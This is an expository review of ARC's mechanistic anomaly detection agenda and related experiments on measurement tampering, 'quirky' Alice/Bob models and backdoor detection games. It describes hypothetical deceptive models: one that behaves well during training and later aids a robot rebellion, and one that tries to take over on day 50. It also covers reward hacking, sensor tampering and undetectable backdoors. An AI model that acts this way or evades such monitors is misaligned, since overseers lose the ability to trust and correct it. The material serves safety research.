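In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) looked for random neural networks that behave like random reversible circuits. They note that Gay and colleagues had proved that the outputs of such circuits are nearly independent, which confirms that zero avoidance is rare. Each layer of a very wide network changes the correlation between its responses to two different inputs. With tanh, an S-shaped activation function that is as often negative as positive,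 the correlation shrinks toward zero from layer to layer, while with ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, it grows toward 1. Using an approximation for wide networks, they show that the correlation vanishes exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over a bell curve. ReLU meets both conditions once a suitable constant is subtracted from it.

Their version of the conjecture uses random tanh networks with n inputs, each −1 or +1, and n outputs. The property that is supposed to be rare is that no input makes every output negative, but as stated it does not seem rare. There are 2ⁿ inputs, and each has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of making all n outputs negative, so on average one input does. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks have the property, and no verifier could accept all of those while rejecting 99% of random networks. Looking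 at only half of the outputs would fix this, because the chance that a random network has the property would fall to about e^(−2^(n/2)).

Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true. They say that if a no-coincidence conjecture is false, that would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, and that we should then expect to find them inside AI models. ARC says it might change its research direction if its conjecture were refuted. A proof would be less decisive, because the advice that satisfies a verifier need not describe any recognizable structure. ARC thinks its conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason like this than to be false for an unsatisfying reason.

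A trained network also has regularities that do not come from mathematics. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because people write those words together, and no analysis of the weights could show why people do. ARC expects an explanation to take facts like this from the data, just as the network did. Someone could then defend the principle against any unexplained behavior by attributing that behavior to the data. A reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* says that ARC now treats purely computational systems, which have no outside data and so do not allow this defense, as a separate problem.

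## Detecting that a different mechanism is at work

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) means flagging an input on which a model's output arises for a different reason than it did on trusted data. In ARC's plan, this is the step that would use an explanation, and it remains a problem even if every regularity has an explanation that someone can find.

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual objects. Xu gave Filan the example of a factory that rejects any widget whose measurements are far from the average. MAD looks at how a model handles an input, so it need not flag an unusual input. A model that has learned to add may use the same algorithm on numbers larger than any it has received before. A model can also use a different mechanism on an ordinary input. In an example from the Alignment Research Center's 2022 post on MAD, a language model writes a story in which a character gets a factual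 question wrong. The model could write the same text either because it lacks the answer or because it represents the character as ignorant or dishonest.

Let f(x) again be 1 if the model predicts a safe-looking diamond and 0 otherwise, and let E[f] be its average on the trusted data. The problem is to determine, for a new input x*, how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that make f vary on the trusted data and how much from something else.

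### From trusted data to an alarm

Christiano's proposed procedure has four steps.

1. Collect trusted data, and choose a small number ε that is larger than the probability of tampering in those data.
2. Find an explanation π for a regularity in the model's outputs on the trusted data, such as the diamond often appearing safe.
3. Consider every sub-explanation, which keeps some of the mechanisms in π and ignores the others. Call it plausibly good if it still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the regularity.
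4. When the diamond appears safe on a new input, find the plausibly good sub-explanation that accounts for the least of this appearance. If it fails to account for it, raise an alarm.

The last step is cautious because nobody knows which mechanisms in π are bad. If a mechanism accounts for more than ε of the regularity, every plausibly good sub-explanation must include it, so an input that relies on it passes. A rarer mechanism might be tampering, so an input that relies on it alone raises an alarm.

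The procedure depends on what counts as a sub-explanation. Choosing one should be like picking terms out of a sum. If a sub-explanation could instead accept or reject arbitrary individual cases, someone could fit one to any input, and the test would be useless.

In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's post, Charlie Steiner worried that the detector would be a second AI system, which might need a third to check it. Christiano replied that finding an explanation and finding a suitable sub-explanation are both problems in NP, so a program could check the answers and nobody would have to trust the system that found them. Such a check would require a formal definition of explanation, which ARC did not have.

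### Three sensors that agree

The following example uses invented numbers and extends a two-sensor case that Xu described to Filan. A vault has two cameras and a pressure plate that registers the diamond's weight. In the trusted data, nobody tampers with anything, and the diamond is in the vault half the time. Each sensor reads "diamond" whenever the diamond is there. When the diamond is absent, each sensor has a 1% chance of reading "diamond" because of a fault of its own.

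Each sensor therefore reads "diamond" with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505. If the sensors were independent, all three would read "diamond" with probability 0.505³, or about 12.9%. The actual probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01³, or just over 50%, because the diamond is a shared cause of the three readings.

| Case | Chance that all three sensors read "diamond" |
|---|---|
| Average over trusted data, if the sensors were unrelated | 12.9% |
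| Average over trusted data, with the diamond as a shared cause | 50.00005% |
| New situation, with the diamond in place | 100% |
| New situation, after a robber takes the diamond and fakes every reading | 100% |

The last two rows are the same, so agreement between the sensors does not reveal the theft. But the mechanisms behind the agreement differ. On the trusted data, the diamond accounts for all but one part in a million of the agreement. The rest comes from three faults that happen to coincide. If ε is 1 in 100,000, a plausibly good sub-explanation can leave out this coincidence but not the diamond.

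Suppose the predictor represents each faked reading the same way it represents a fault. The sub-explanation accounts for the sensors' agreement when the diamond is in place. But if the robber has faked the readings, the sub-explanation contains nothing that would make all three sensors read "diamond" at once, so the procedure raises an alarm.

Filan objected that a plan to fool the sensors is itself a shared cause, since a competent system trying to make every sensor read "diamond" will probably succeed. Xu answered that an explanation has to include the steps by which the plan works, which go through each sensor separately. He also called this part of the theory confusing. The example avoids the difficulty by assuming that the predictor represents the three fakes as separate faults.

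### Deceptive alignment and reward hacking

Christiano hopes that MAD would also help with deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because this serves some other goal. In his example, a video predictor is trying to increase the number of paperclips in the world. It predicts accurately during training, because otherwise its developers would change it, but once in use it gives false predictions that help start a robot rebellion. On the trusted data, its decision to answer honestly stays fixed and its outputs vary with its beliefs about the world, whereas during the rebellion its outputs vary with its strategy.

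Filan gave Xu a harder case, in which a model checks each day whether it is day 50. The model behaves well on every other day and tries to take over the world on day 50. This case is harder because the same check runs every day, so day 50 may not seem to involve a new mechanism. Xu replied that any explanation of the model's good behavior during training has to include the fact that the check always gave the same result. That part of the explanation is false on day 50, so the detector could raise an alarm without any information about what the model would do next.

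Vikrant Varma raised a similar objection in the Alignment Research Center's comments, arguing that if a model reasons about whether to deceive people throughout training, this reasoning is one of the causes of its normal outputs, so the explanation π will include it. Christiano answered that a sub-explanation could replace the result of the reasoning with the constant "tell the truth". This sub-explanation would still account for the training data but not for a later lie.

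These answers work if the decision is a separate step whose result never changed during training. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts that a deceptive model could be divided into steps so easily. ARC recommends his 2025 posts to readers who want to understand the objections to its research plans. He argues that a model that always acts to gain long-term power would betray people for the same reason it had behaved well. Defining its usual reason more narrowly might catch the betrayal, but could also raise many false alarms. He sees no argument that a suitable definition must exist.

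An alarm may also come too late to help. Developers could shut the system down and retrain it on the flagged case, but Christiano notes that even a temporary shutdown could be catastrophic in some high-stakes situations. In others, people may be unable to judge how to respond.

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend, as the robot arm did when it only appeared to grasp the ball. Mike Winer, who wrote ARC's 2026 overview, says that a working form of MAD would solve both reward hacking and deceptive alignment. Developers would explain the model's low loss, and the detector would look for inputs on which the loss is low for the wrong reason. If a detector could distinguish a world that looks good because it is good from one where someone has hacked the cameras, developers could also use it to choose what to reward.

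### Using a slow model to define the right answer

ARC often studies a simpler problem called safe distillation, in which an anomaly is clearly defined. A trusted model, T, solves tasks slowly, using long chains of reasoning. Developers train another model, U, to solve the same tasks much faster. They worry that U may give good answers only until it detects that training is over. The goal is to detect when U's answer differs from the one T would give, in about the time U takes and without running T.

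This could be possible because U normally gets the same answers as T, so the information needed to predict T's answer should be somewhere in U. But it is unclear how a detector would use T. According to Matolcsi, ARC's rough idea was to find parts of U and T that play equivalent roles, and so locate the parts of U that predict T's answer without deception.

Matolcsi thinks this looks infeasible in the worst case. Suppose T plays chess by searching through every possible continuation, which takes exponential time, while U is a neural network that plays very well. They often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching U's activations to parts of an exhaustive search. He is almost as pessimistic about more realistic cases, where T might reason at length, search the web or consult people while U answers immediately. An explanation of why they agree would then have to include facts about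 the web and about people. He concludes that having a slow, reliable model clarifies the question but does little to help answer it. He says ARC expects MAD to require a solution to safe distillation, so this difficulty matters for the whole approach.

### Tampering in the trusted data

The procedure allows for some tampering in the trusted data, as long as it accounts for less than ε of the regularity. If it accounts for more, every plausibly good sub-explanation may have to include it, in which case the detector will accept it as normal. Developers can guard against this by choosing a larger ε, but then the detector will also reject more rare, harmless mechanisms.

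Christiano illustrates the drawback with a model that has a billion equally important mechanisms for predicting that objects stay where they are. If ε is one in a billion, a sub-explanation can leave out any one of them, so a normal input that relies on only one mechanism triggers a false alarm. He considers such errors mild and manageable. Developers could reduce ε by preparing cleaner data, or have the AI system propose plans that rely on the usual mixture of mechanisms.

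It is harder to know that the trusted data are clean. If an AI system chose the actions in them, it may already have been fooling the sensors. Xu suggested starting from a system with random weights, whose actions are too incoherent to hack every sensor, and checking whether the sensors respond to later versions for the same reasons. He said he did not quite know how this would work. Matolcsi thinks any training set diverse enough to be useful probably contains small acts of subversion. If he is right, a later betrayal would partly resemble the data the detector was trained on.

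### Harmless novelty

A detector that flags every new mechanism will also flag harmless ones. If a model was trained only on dates before 2024, January 1, 2024 will break a pattern that held throughout its training, just as happened with the day-50 model. Xu considers these false alarms tolerable if new situations come from the same source as the trusted data. A mechanism that never appeared in a million trusted situations probably occurs in not much more than one in a million new ones, so flagging every new mechanism would raise few false alarms. People can inspect each alarm and add harmless mechanisms to the trusted set.

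This reasoning fails when the world changes. If the trusted data contains no attempts to steal the diamond, a clever defense against a robber is as new as a hacked camera. In the comments on the 2022 post, Vaniver gave the example of a new cure for cancer, which can't work for the normal reason because no such cure existed before. Christiano replied that the patient may be healthy for any reason, as long as they appear healthy on camera for the normal reason.

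To make this distinction, Christiano proposes using several sensors to identify the diamond as the point where their causes first come together. Xu explains the idea with five levers, each of which costs $1 to pull. Pulling the first three builds a wall that stops a robber. The fourth and fifth each make a different sensor read "diamond". Pulling the last two is the cheapest way to get two good readings, at $2 instead of $3 for the wall. Neither the wall nor the tampering occurred in the trusted data, so the basic procedure would flag both.

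The revised procedure also requires that, on the new input, a sub-explanation account for each sensor's reading separately, while accounting for as little as possible of their agreement. With the wall, it can account for the individual readings only by including the fact that the wall kept the diamond safe. It must also include the link from a safe diamond to agreement between the sensors, because this link accounts for most of the agreement in the trusted data. Together, these explain the agreement on the new input, so the detector raises no alarm. With the last two levers, each reading has its own cause, and a sub-explanation can leave out the rare cases in which such causes coincide. The agreement remains unexplained, so the detector raises an alarm.

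Christiano thought this looked plausible for simple explanations such as cumulant propagation, but mostly put it aside until ARC had a better account of explanations. He also argued that MAD would be useful without it. A system limited to familiar mechanisms could still be superhuman in many ways, and for deceptive alignment it may be enough to flag an unfamiliar situation and have people examine it.

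Matolcsi expects false alarms to be a much larger problem. In his example, a robber attacks with a swarm of tiny robots, and the AI system destroys them with a swarm of its own. He finds it hard to believe that any boundary would include this defense among the usual mechanisms but exclude sensor tampering. He suspects that even an unfamiliar type of drill could raise an alarm. His colleagues agreed that some harmless events would raise alarms but expected those events to be more outlandish than a new drill. He doubted that this was a real disagreement, because nobody had a working algorithm whose alarms they could predict.

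By the time Matolcsi wrote, ARC had a related proposal based on the fragility of tampering. If someone deletes half the steps of an honest plan to defend the diamond, a thief may get in, but the camera images will still be consistent with each other. If the plan was to fake two cameras, deleting half its steps may leave one showing the diamond and the other showing an empty vault. A detector could therefore run the predictor on plans with various steps deleted and look for contradictory images.

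Matolcsi thinks this idea is clever but has several objections. There are exponentially many ways to delete steps, though he thinks an efficient search could probably handle that. A system could also hire people to do the tampering, and deleting parts of its instructions to them might not produce contradictory images. The detector would then have to delete parts of the explanation instead, such as the fact that these people will tamper with one of the cameras. But an explanation of an honest plan also depends on facts like the constancy of gravity, and he has no idea how deleting those would change the predicted images.

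Another problem arises when the robber, rather than the system, tampers with the cameras. An honest system might protect both the diamond and every camera. Deleting half of its actions leaves half the cameras unprotected, so the images contradict each other and the honest plan looks like tampering. According to Matolcsi, ARC accepts this weakness and has no solution. An ARC researcher who replied to him counted false alarms among the most important objections to ARC's plan, but said that Christiano still seemed to think ARC could overcome them.

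### Explanations that cover both mechanisms

An explanation could also be so broad that it misses a theft, an error that would be less visible than a false alarm. In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's post, Ramana Kumar pointed out that π describes a network's circuits, which need not correspond to human ideas about diamonds. On the trusted data, a group of circuits might behave as if it represented lasting objects without really doing so. When a robber swaps the diamond, the same circuits could produce the same prediction, and π would still account for it.

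Christiano replied that the procedure works if any plausibly good sub-explanation accounts for the trusted data but not for the new case, so it does not rely on a single explanation. He was willing to assume the model's concepts were as strange as possible, and asked for a concrete example of what the robber does and how the network represents it. He knew of no such example and tentatively believed that none could exist.

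Kumar then called the approach unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a predictor that "knows" the diamond is unsafe even though the usual explanation still applies, but whenever that explanation applies, someone could deny that the predictor has this knowledge. This criticism seems fair as long as neither "knowledge" nor "explanation" has a formal definition, because a defender can adjust either term to dismiss a proposed counterexample.

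### Primes and their imitators

Even if two mechanisms are clearly different, there may be no efficient way to tell which one is at work. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022), by Christiano, explores this possibility using a test for prime numbers. To apply the Fermat test to a number n, we pick a random smaller number a and compute the remainder when aⁿ is divided by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. Every prime passes, whatever the choice of a.

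Most other numbers soon fail. In lecture notes on primality, Sutherland gives the example of n = 91. For a = 2 the remainder is 37, so 91 is not prime. The number 341, which is 11 × 31, passes with a = 2 but fails with a = 3, where the remainder is 168. A few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

Primes and Carmichael numbers pass for different reasons. A number n with no repeated prime factors passes for every a exactly when p − 1 divides n − 1 for each of its prime factors p. If n is prime, its only prime factor is n, and n − 1 divides itself. For 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, the values of p − 1 are 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560.

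Suppose we had only the Fermat test and used it to search for a large prime with some other property. If the property is rare among primes but common among composite numbers, the search may return a Carmichael number. Similarly, a search for plans that lead to good sensor readings may return one that involves tampering. The search can find such a plan using only predicted readings, so the danger remains even if, as one commenter argued, a predictor that can't distinguish plans with tampering from those without it merely lacks a capability.

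For primes, the Miller-Rabin test solves this problem. If n is prime, a number's square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n only if the number itself leaves 1 or n − 1. The test looks for exceptions. For example, 2²⁸⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, but its square root, 2¹⁴⁰, leaves 67. Since 67 is neither 1 nor 560, 561 can't be prime.

A detector might not be able to find such a test for itself. People used the Fermat test for a long time before they had a good way to exclude Carmichael numbers, and Christiano saw no automatic method of turning the Fermat test into one that excludes them. The stronger tests are also more complex, so gradient descent might learn the Fermat test and miss them. Obfuscated circuits pose a similar problem, because a test that separates two mechanisms may exist but be too hard to find from the finished circuit.

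Christiano had no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms that no known efficient test could tell apart. He considered this weak evidence that such a test always exists, because that claim covers every possible circuit. He gave about a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim is true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering.

If the claim is false for sensor tampering, other methods have problems too. Rewarding a reporter for honest answers does not help if no efficient network can compute them, and neither does inspecting the predictor by hand. Christiano considered making sensors so robust that tampering is harder than doing the task properly. He also considered a weaker standard, under which nobody could fool the sensors by accident. A system that plans to tamper might then have to represent this aim in a way that a detector could find. Another option he considered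 was to check separately that a model understands its situation well enough to distinguish tampering from success. All of these options need assumptions beyond a difference in mechanism.

### A hope without a conjecture

In 2023 Xu told Filan that work on MAD would most likely produce nothing, but that he expected it to help with both deceptive alignment and latent knowledge if it succeeded. Three years later, in ARC's overview, Winer writes that the hope for MAD is sensible in plain English, but that "nobody has managed to turn it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture" or offered serious evidence for it. He can't describe how MAD would work and does not think anyone else at ARC can.

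Many of Winer's colleagues still believe that MAD is possible, but he lists it as an optional part of ARC's plan and says it is mostly on hold while the organization works on explaining why models get a low loss. Without a precise conjecture, even a proof that some detector fails would not rule out success under a different definition of "mechanism". *MAD Agenda*, a plan by a researcher outside ARC, sets out to propose mathematical conjectures that would be progress to prove or refute, though the researcher was still working on how to define the problems. Without waiting for a definition, experimenters have tested detectors on models whose mechanisms they already know to be different.

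## Experiments on anomaly detection in language models

Experimenters have used statistics of a model's activations instead of heuristic explanations, which are harder to compute. Their detectors record these statistics on trusted data, then flag new inputs on which they look unusual. The experimenters create the difference between normal and anomalous inputs themselves, so they know which inputs a detector should flag.

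The usual measure of a detector in these experiments is its AUROC, the probability that it assigns a higher anomaly score to a randomly chosen anomalous input than to a randomly chosen normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

### Tampering with measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), by Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, reported the first experiments aimed at using the structure that ARC's theory describes. The team built four datasets. Each example is a text with several measurements, which are imperfect yes-or-no signs that some outcome occurred.

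| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | How the measurements can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A diamond is still in the vault after a short program runs | The vault's maximum shine, its maximum hardness and its printed description | The program adds decoys or rewrites the functions that report on the vault |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story reaches its profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records | The AI forges the evidence |
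| Text properties | A text meets a condition that triggers three edits | Whether the edited text has positive emotions, predictions and a reference to a movie | Other conditions trigger similar edits |
| Function correctness | A computer program is correct | The results of 5 to 10 tests | A faulty program passes every test |

Tampering means that every measurement is positive although the outcome did not occur. In one vault program, a robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and other code has already set the reported shine and description. The measurements are always correct in the trusted data. The untrusted data include some tampering, but those examples are never labeled for the detector. Of the 20,000 untrusted vault programs in the training data, 10% contain successful tampering and another 15% produce conflicting measurements.

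Roger and colleagues trained language models with between 350 million and 7 billion weights to predict the measurements. AUROC for predicting a single measurement ranged from 0.97 on the vault programs to 0.77 on function correctness. They then looked for signs of tampering in the models' activations, mostly with linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, with weights trained to predict some fact about the input. They compared four main methods:

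- Probing for evidence of tampering trains a probe to separate trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree. The hope is that successful tampering resembles failed tampering inside the model.
- Dirtiness probing trains a probe to separate trusted examples with all-positive measurements from untrusted ones. It relies on tampering being stranger than an honest success.
- Probing after concept erasure removes the direction in the activations that indicates whether all the measurements are positive. It then trains a probe on the trusted data, which has to use some other information.
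- Exclusion fine-tuning leaves out part of the untrusted data when training the model to predict whether all the measurements are positive. This gives the model less reason to connect signs of tampering with that prediction.

Christiano helped devise exclusion fine-tuning and probing for evidence of tampering. Probing for evidence relies on the contradictory readings that incomplete tampering produces, as does ARC's later idea of deleting steps from a plan.

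On the vault programs, four methods beat simple baselines such as training on the trusted data alone. Roger and colleagues write in their discussion that these methods almost matched a probe trained on the true outcomes, but they write in their detailed results that none came close. On the stories, probing for evidence did best, but it scored far below a probe trained on the true outcomes, which was nearly perfect. Some of the simple baselines did worse than chance, so they tended to rate tampering as more genuine than real success. Probing for evidence also beat the baselines on text properties, but no method did much better than the baselines on function correctness.

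The methods worked best on the vault programs, which Roger and colleagues consider their least realistic dataset. The researchers could not tell whether the methods or the data caused the failures on the other datasets. In the function dataset, for example, disagreement between tests is weak evidence of tampering because an ordinary bug can also make tests disagree.

For at least some of these datasets, it would be simpler to ask a capable language model whether the outcome occurred, which is how GPT-4 supplied the "true" outcomes for the stories. Roger and colleagues ruled out asking directly because they wanted methods that might work when a model understands more than people do. In that situation, a direct question might only get the human simulator's answer.

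### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained "quirky" models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to follow an unreliable rule when it contains "Bob". In the addition task, the unreliable rule adds one to the first digit of the correct sum, so a model accepts 23 + 45 = 68 when the prompt contains "Alice" and 23 + 45 = 78 when it contains "Bob". They trained 96 quirky models, one for each combination of 12 tasks and 8 base models.

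The team first tried to recover the right answers directly. They trained probes on Alice's easy questions, where the truth and the model's output are the same, so a probe could have learned to track either one. The same kind of ambiguity exists between the honest reporter and the human simulator. On Bob's prompts, where the truth and the model's output differ, probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth. The best method recovered 75% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance on Bob's hard questions.

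That is encouraging for eliciting latent knowledge, but the setup may make the task easier than it would be in practice. The training that taught the models Bob's mistakes also rewarded correct answers to Alice, so it favored models that kept the truth available.

Mallen and colleagues also built an anomaly detector that needed no examples of Bob's behavior. They collected the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the outputs for each new input were from the average. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each output varies and which outputs vary together. Suppose two outputs each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.9. If both are 1 above average, the distance is about 1.0. If one is 1 above and the other 1 below, the distance is about 4.5, because the two rarely move in opposite directions. The detector's AUROC for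 distinguishing Bob's hard questions from Alice's was 0.95.

However, a detector could do this just by checking for the name "Alice". EleutherAI, the research group that had led the project, made the test harder by using 16 names for which the model should answer correctly and 16 for which it should follow Bob's rules. The trusted data contain only easy questions and four names from the first group. The test uses hard questions and 12 new names from each group. On most tasks, this change lowered the detector's score or did not improve it.

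### Comparing detectors

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, compared many detectors on this harder test, using Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 3.1 8B. Some detectors use activations directly, while others use attribution patching, which estimates how the answer would change if an attention head's activation were replaced, for example by its average. A variant called probe shift estimates how such replacements would affect a probe trained to predict the model's output.

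Apart from the Mahalanobis distance, the main scoring rule was the local outlier factor, which measures how isolated an input is compared with its nearest neighbors in the trusted data. The table gives the average AUROC across tasks for each type of feature, using whichever scoring rule did best.

| Features | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Attribution patching | 0.85 | 0.73 |
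| Probe shift | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Not reported | 0.74 |
| Activations transformed by a normalizing flow (a learned, reversible function) | Not reported | 0.74 |
| Probe trained to recognize common misconceptions | 0.64 | Not reported |
| Sensitivity of the answer to rephrasing | 0.51 | Not reported |
| Activations, with unlabeled test data also available | 0.94 | 0.79 |

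These averages depend on details of the method. For the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, the paper reports an average of 0.82, while EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports 0.87.

The more elaborate features gave little or no advantage. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* concludes that none of the attribution methods consistently beat baselines that look only at activations. Most detectors based on activations also did well or badly on the same tasks. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's scores correlated at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those of a detector that counts new sparse autoencoder features. Attribution scores were less similar, with a correlation of 0.60. On Mistral's inference task, which asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, the local outlier factor scored 0.96 with attribution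 and 0.51 with activations. But simply combining the two kinds of features did not raise the average score.

The best detector, in the last row of the table, uses a score called quantum entropy. It finds directions in which the activations vary more in the test data than in the trusted data. This works well if many anomalies share one cause, as Bob's mistakes do within each task. It would be less useful for a betrayal that had never happened before, because there would be no similar cases to learn from.

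### Where detection failed

The averages hide large differences between tasks. In the next table, "trusted only" is the average AUROC of the detectors trained on trusted data alone, and "with test data" is the AUROC of the quantum entropy detector.

| Task | Mistral, trusted only | Mistral, with test data | Llama, trusted only | Llama, with test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
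| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | Not reported | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Inference between sentences | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

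The science questions are accidentally flawed because the correct answer is "true" for over 99% of the easy ones and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. Alice's hard questions therefore differ from the trusted data for a reason unrelated to Bob, an example of harmless novelty.

Llama's results are more worrying. It did not properly learn to imitate Bob on three of the non-arithmetic tasks, so there was little for a detector to find. But most detectors also did little better than chance on city populations and sentiment, where Llama did learn Bob's behavior. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* concludes that a model could develop practically important anomalous behavior that these methods would not reliably detect. Llama was also the more capable model, but Johnston and colleagues could not tell from two models whether detection gets harder as models improve. Both models are small by the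 standards of 2026.

The Mahalanobis detector tends to succeed when Alice's and Bob's prompts produce clearly different activations on average. The squared distance between the two average activations, divided by the total variance of the activations, accounts for most of the variation in the detector's performance. Detection never worked well when this ratio was below 0.01 and rarely worked badly when it was above 0.1.

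Such a difference may not come from how the model reaches its answer. Mistral barely learned to answer Bob's modular addition questions differently, yet the quantum entropy detector separated them perfectly from Alice's. The model may represent which group a name belongs to without using that information much. This possibility also makes it harder to interpret the result that would otherwise be most relevant to ARC. On questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer, the quantum entropy detector had an AUROC of 0.93 with Mistral, nearly as high as the 0.96 on questions where they disagree. The detector may have responded to a difference in how the model reached the same answer, or just to the different kind of name in the prompt.

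EleutherAI found some evidence of a mechanism that switches between the two behaviors. When the team swapped activations between otherwise identical prompts for Alice and Bob, a connection between two late layers of Mistral appeared to play a large role on several tasks. But this analysis requires known examples of Bob's behavior, so it could not be used to detect unknown anomalies.

None of these experiments tests whether an explanation has stopped applying. The Mahalanobis detector uses a statistical model of the activations, as ARC's explanations might, but the detector's model only describes which activations are typical and doesn't have to explain the answer they lead to. The detector can therefore flag unusual activations when the language model is still answering for its usual reason, and it could miss a change in that reason if the activations stay within their usual range. Attribution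 patching is closer to ARC's idea because it estimates how parts of the network affect the answer, but it is still only used to check whether those effects are unusual. The successes and failures of these methods are therefore only weak evidence for or against ARC's proposal.

A detector with a high AUROC may still be impractical when anomalies are rare. Suppose the scores of normal and anomalous inputs follow bell curves of equal width and the AUROC is 0.95. A threshold that flags 10% of normal inputs then catches about 85% of anomalies. If 100 of 100,000 inputs are anomalous, the detector catches about 85 of them and raises 9,990 false alarms. Deliberate evasion would make detection even harder, and neither Redwood Research nor EleutherAI tested its detectors against it.

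Johnston and colleagues think that simple detectors may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and more realistic tests. After the results with Llama, EleutherAI made this work a lower priority until someone had "a compelling and significantly novel approach".

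## What backdoors show about hidden mechanisms

EleutherAI's results were hard to interpret partly because nobody knew for certain when a model had reached an answer by a different mechanism. Backdoors make this question more definite. Suppose someone changes a function f into f*, which gives the same output on almost every input but a different output on a trigger input x*. A detector should flag the case where f* receives x*, but not the case where f receives an ordinary input. The trigger hardly ever occurs in trusted data, so the change has almost no effect there.

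Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares the normal model f to a model that always cooperates, and the backdoored model f* to one that cooperates until it finds a clue that training is over. The clue corresponds to the backdoor's trigger. An attacker creates a backdoor on purpose, whereas a deceptive model would come from ordinary training, so the analogy treats the training process as an attacker. ARC acknowledges that an attacker with no constraints always wins, but that any particular constraint may be unrealistic.

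### Judging a model without an input

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a company that trains a model for a client can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect. One version of the result applies to any classifier, but assumes that the client can only run the model. The client then can't find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. In the other version, the client can't tell whether the network has a backdoor even with the training data and a full description of the network. As *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out, this stronger result covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, which excludes pretrained models.

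In both versions the client has to judge the model as a whole. A mechanistic anomaly detector has the easier task of checking one input at a time while the model is in use. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a defense that also works on one input at a time, adding random noise to it before running the classifier. This can neutralize a backdoor if the client knows roughly how much an attacker would alter an input, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare for it.

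### The backdoor game

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) modeled the detection of backdoors at run time as a game between an attacker and a defender. The game concerns a class F of functions that take n bits and output 0 or 1.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
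2. The trigger x* is a random draw from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It is valid if it differs from f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs from D.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input, or f* with x*. The defender can read the function's full description, see its outputs on random inputs from D, and must accept or reject.

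The defender wins by accepting the original function or rejecting the backdoored function f*, and also wins if f* is not valid. The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. A confidence of 50% is trivial because a coin flip achieves it.

Defense is possible because the trigger is random. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could take any two functions that differ on one rare input and call either of them the original. It also matters that the attacker picks the original function before the trigger is drawn. Suppose F is a set of locks, each of which opens for exactly one of 1,000 equally likely codes. The attacker picks a lock, and then the trigger turns out to be some other code. The attacker can change what happens on that code only by switching to the lock it opens. A defender who rejects whenever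 the lock opens wins 99.9% of the time.

If the attacker sees the trigger before choosing the original lock, they can choose the lock that the trigger opens as f and a random other lock as f*, in effect removing a backdoor instead of inserting one. The defender then receives a random lock and an unrelated code in either case, and can only guess.

### Defense with unlimited computation

If the defender has unlimited time, the outcome depends almost entirely on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of F, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. The locks have a VC dimension of 1, because any given code opens some locks and not others, but no lock opens for two codes. The class of all 1,024 ways to label ten inputs has a VC dimension of 10. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters.

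For a class of VC dimension d, Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender has a method that wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and that no method can guarantee more than 1 − (d − 1)ε/2. The defender can always win half the time by guessing, so neither bound applies below 50%. For d = 10, the bounds are as follows.

| Share of inputs the attacker may change (ε) | The defender can guarantee at least | No defender can guarantee more than |
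|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 98.5% | 99.96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 85% | 99.55% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 95.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% | 55% |

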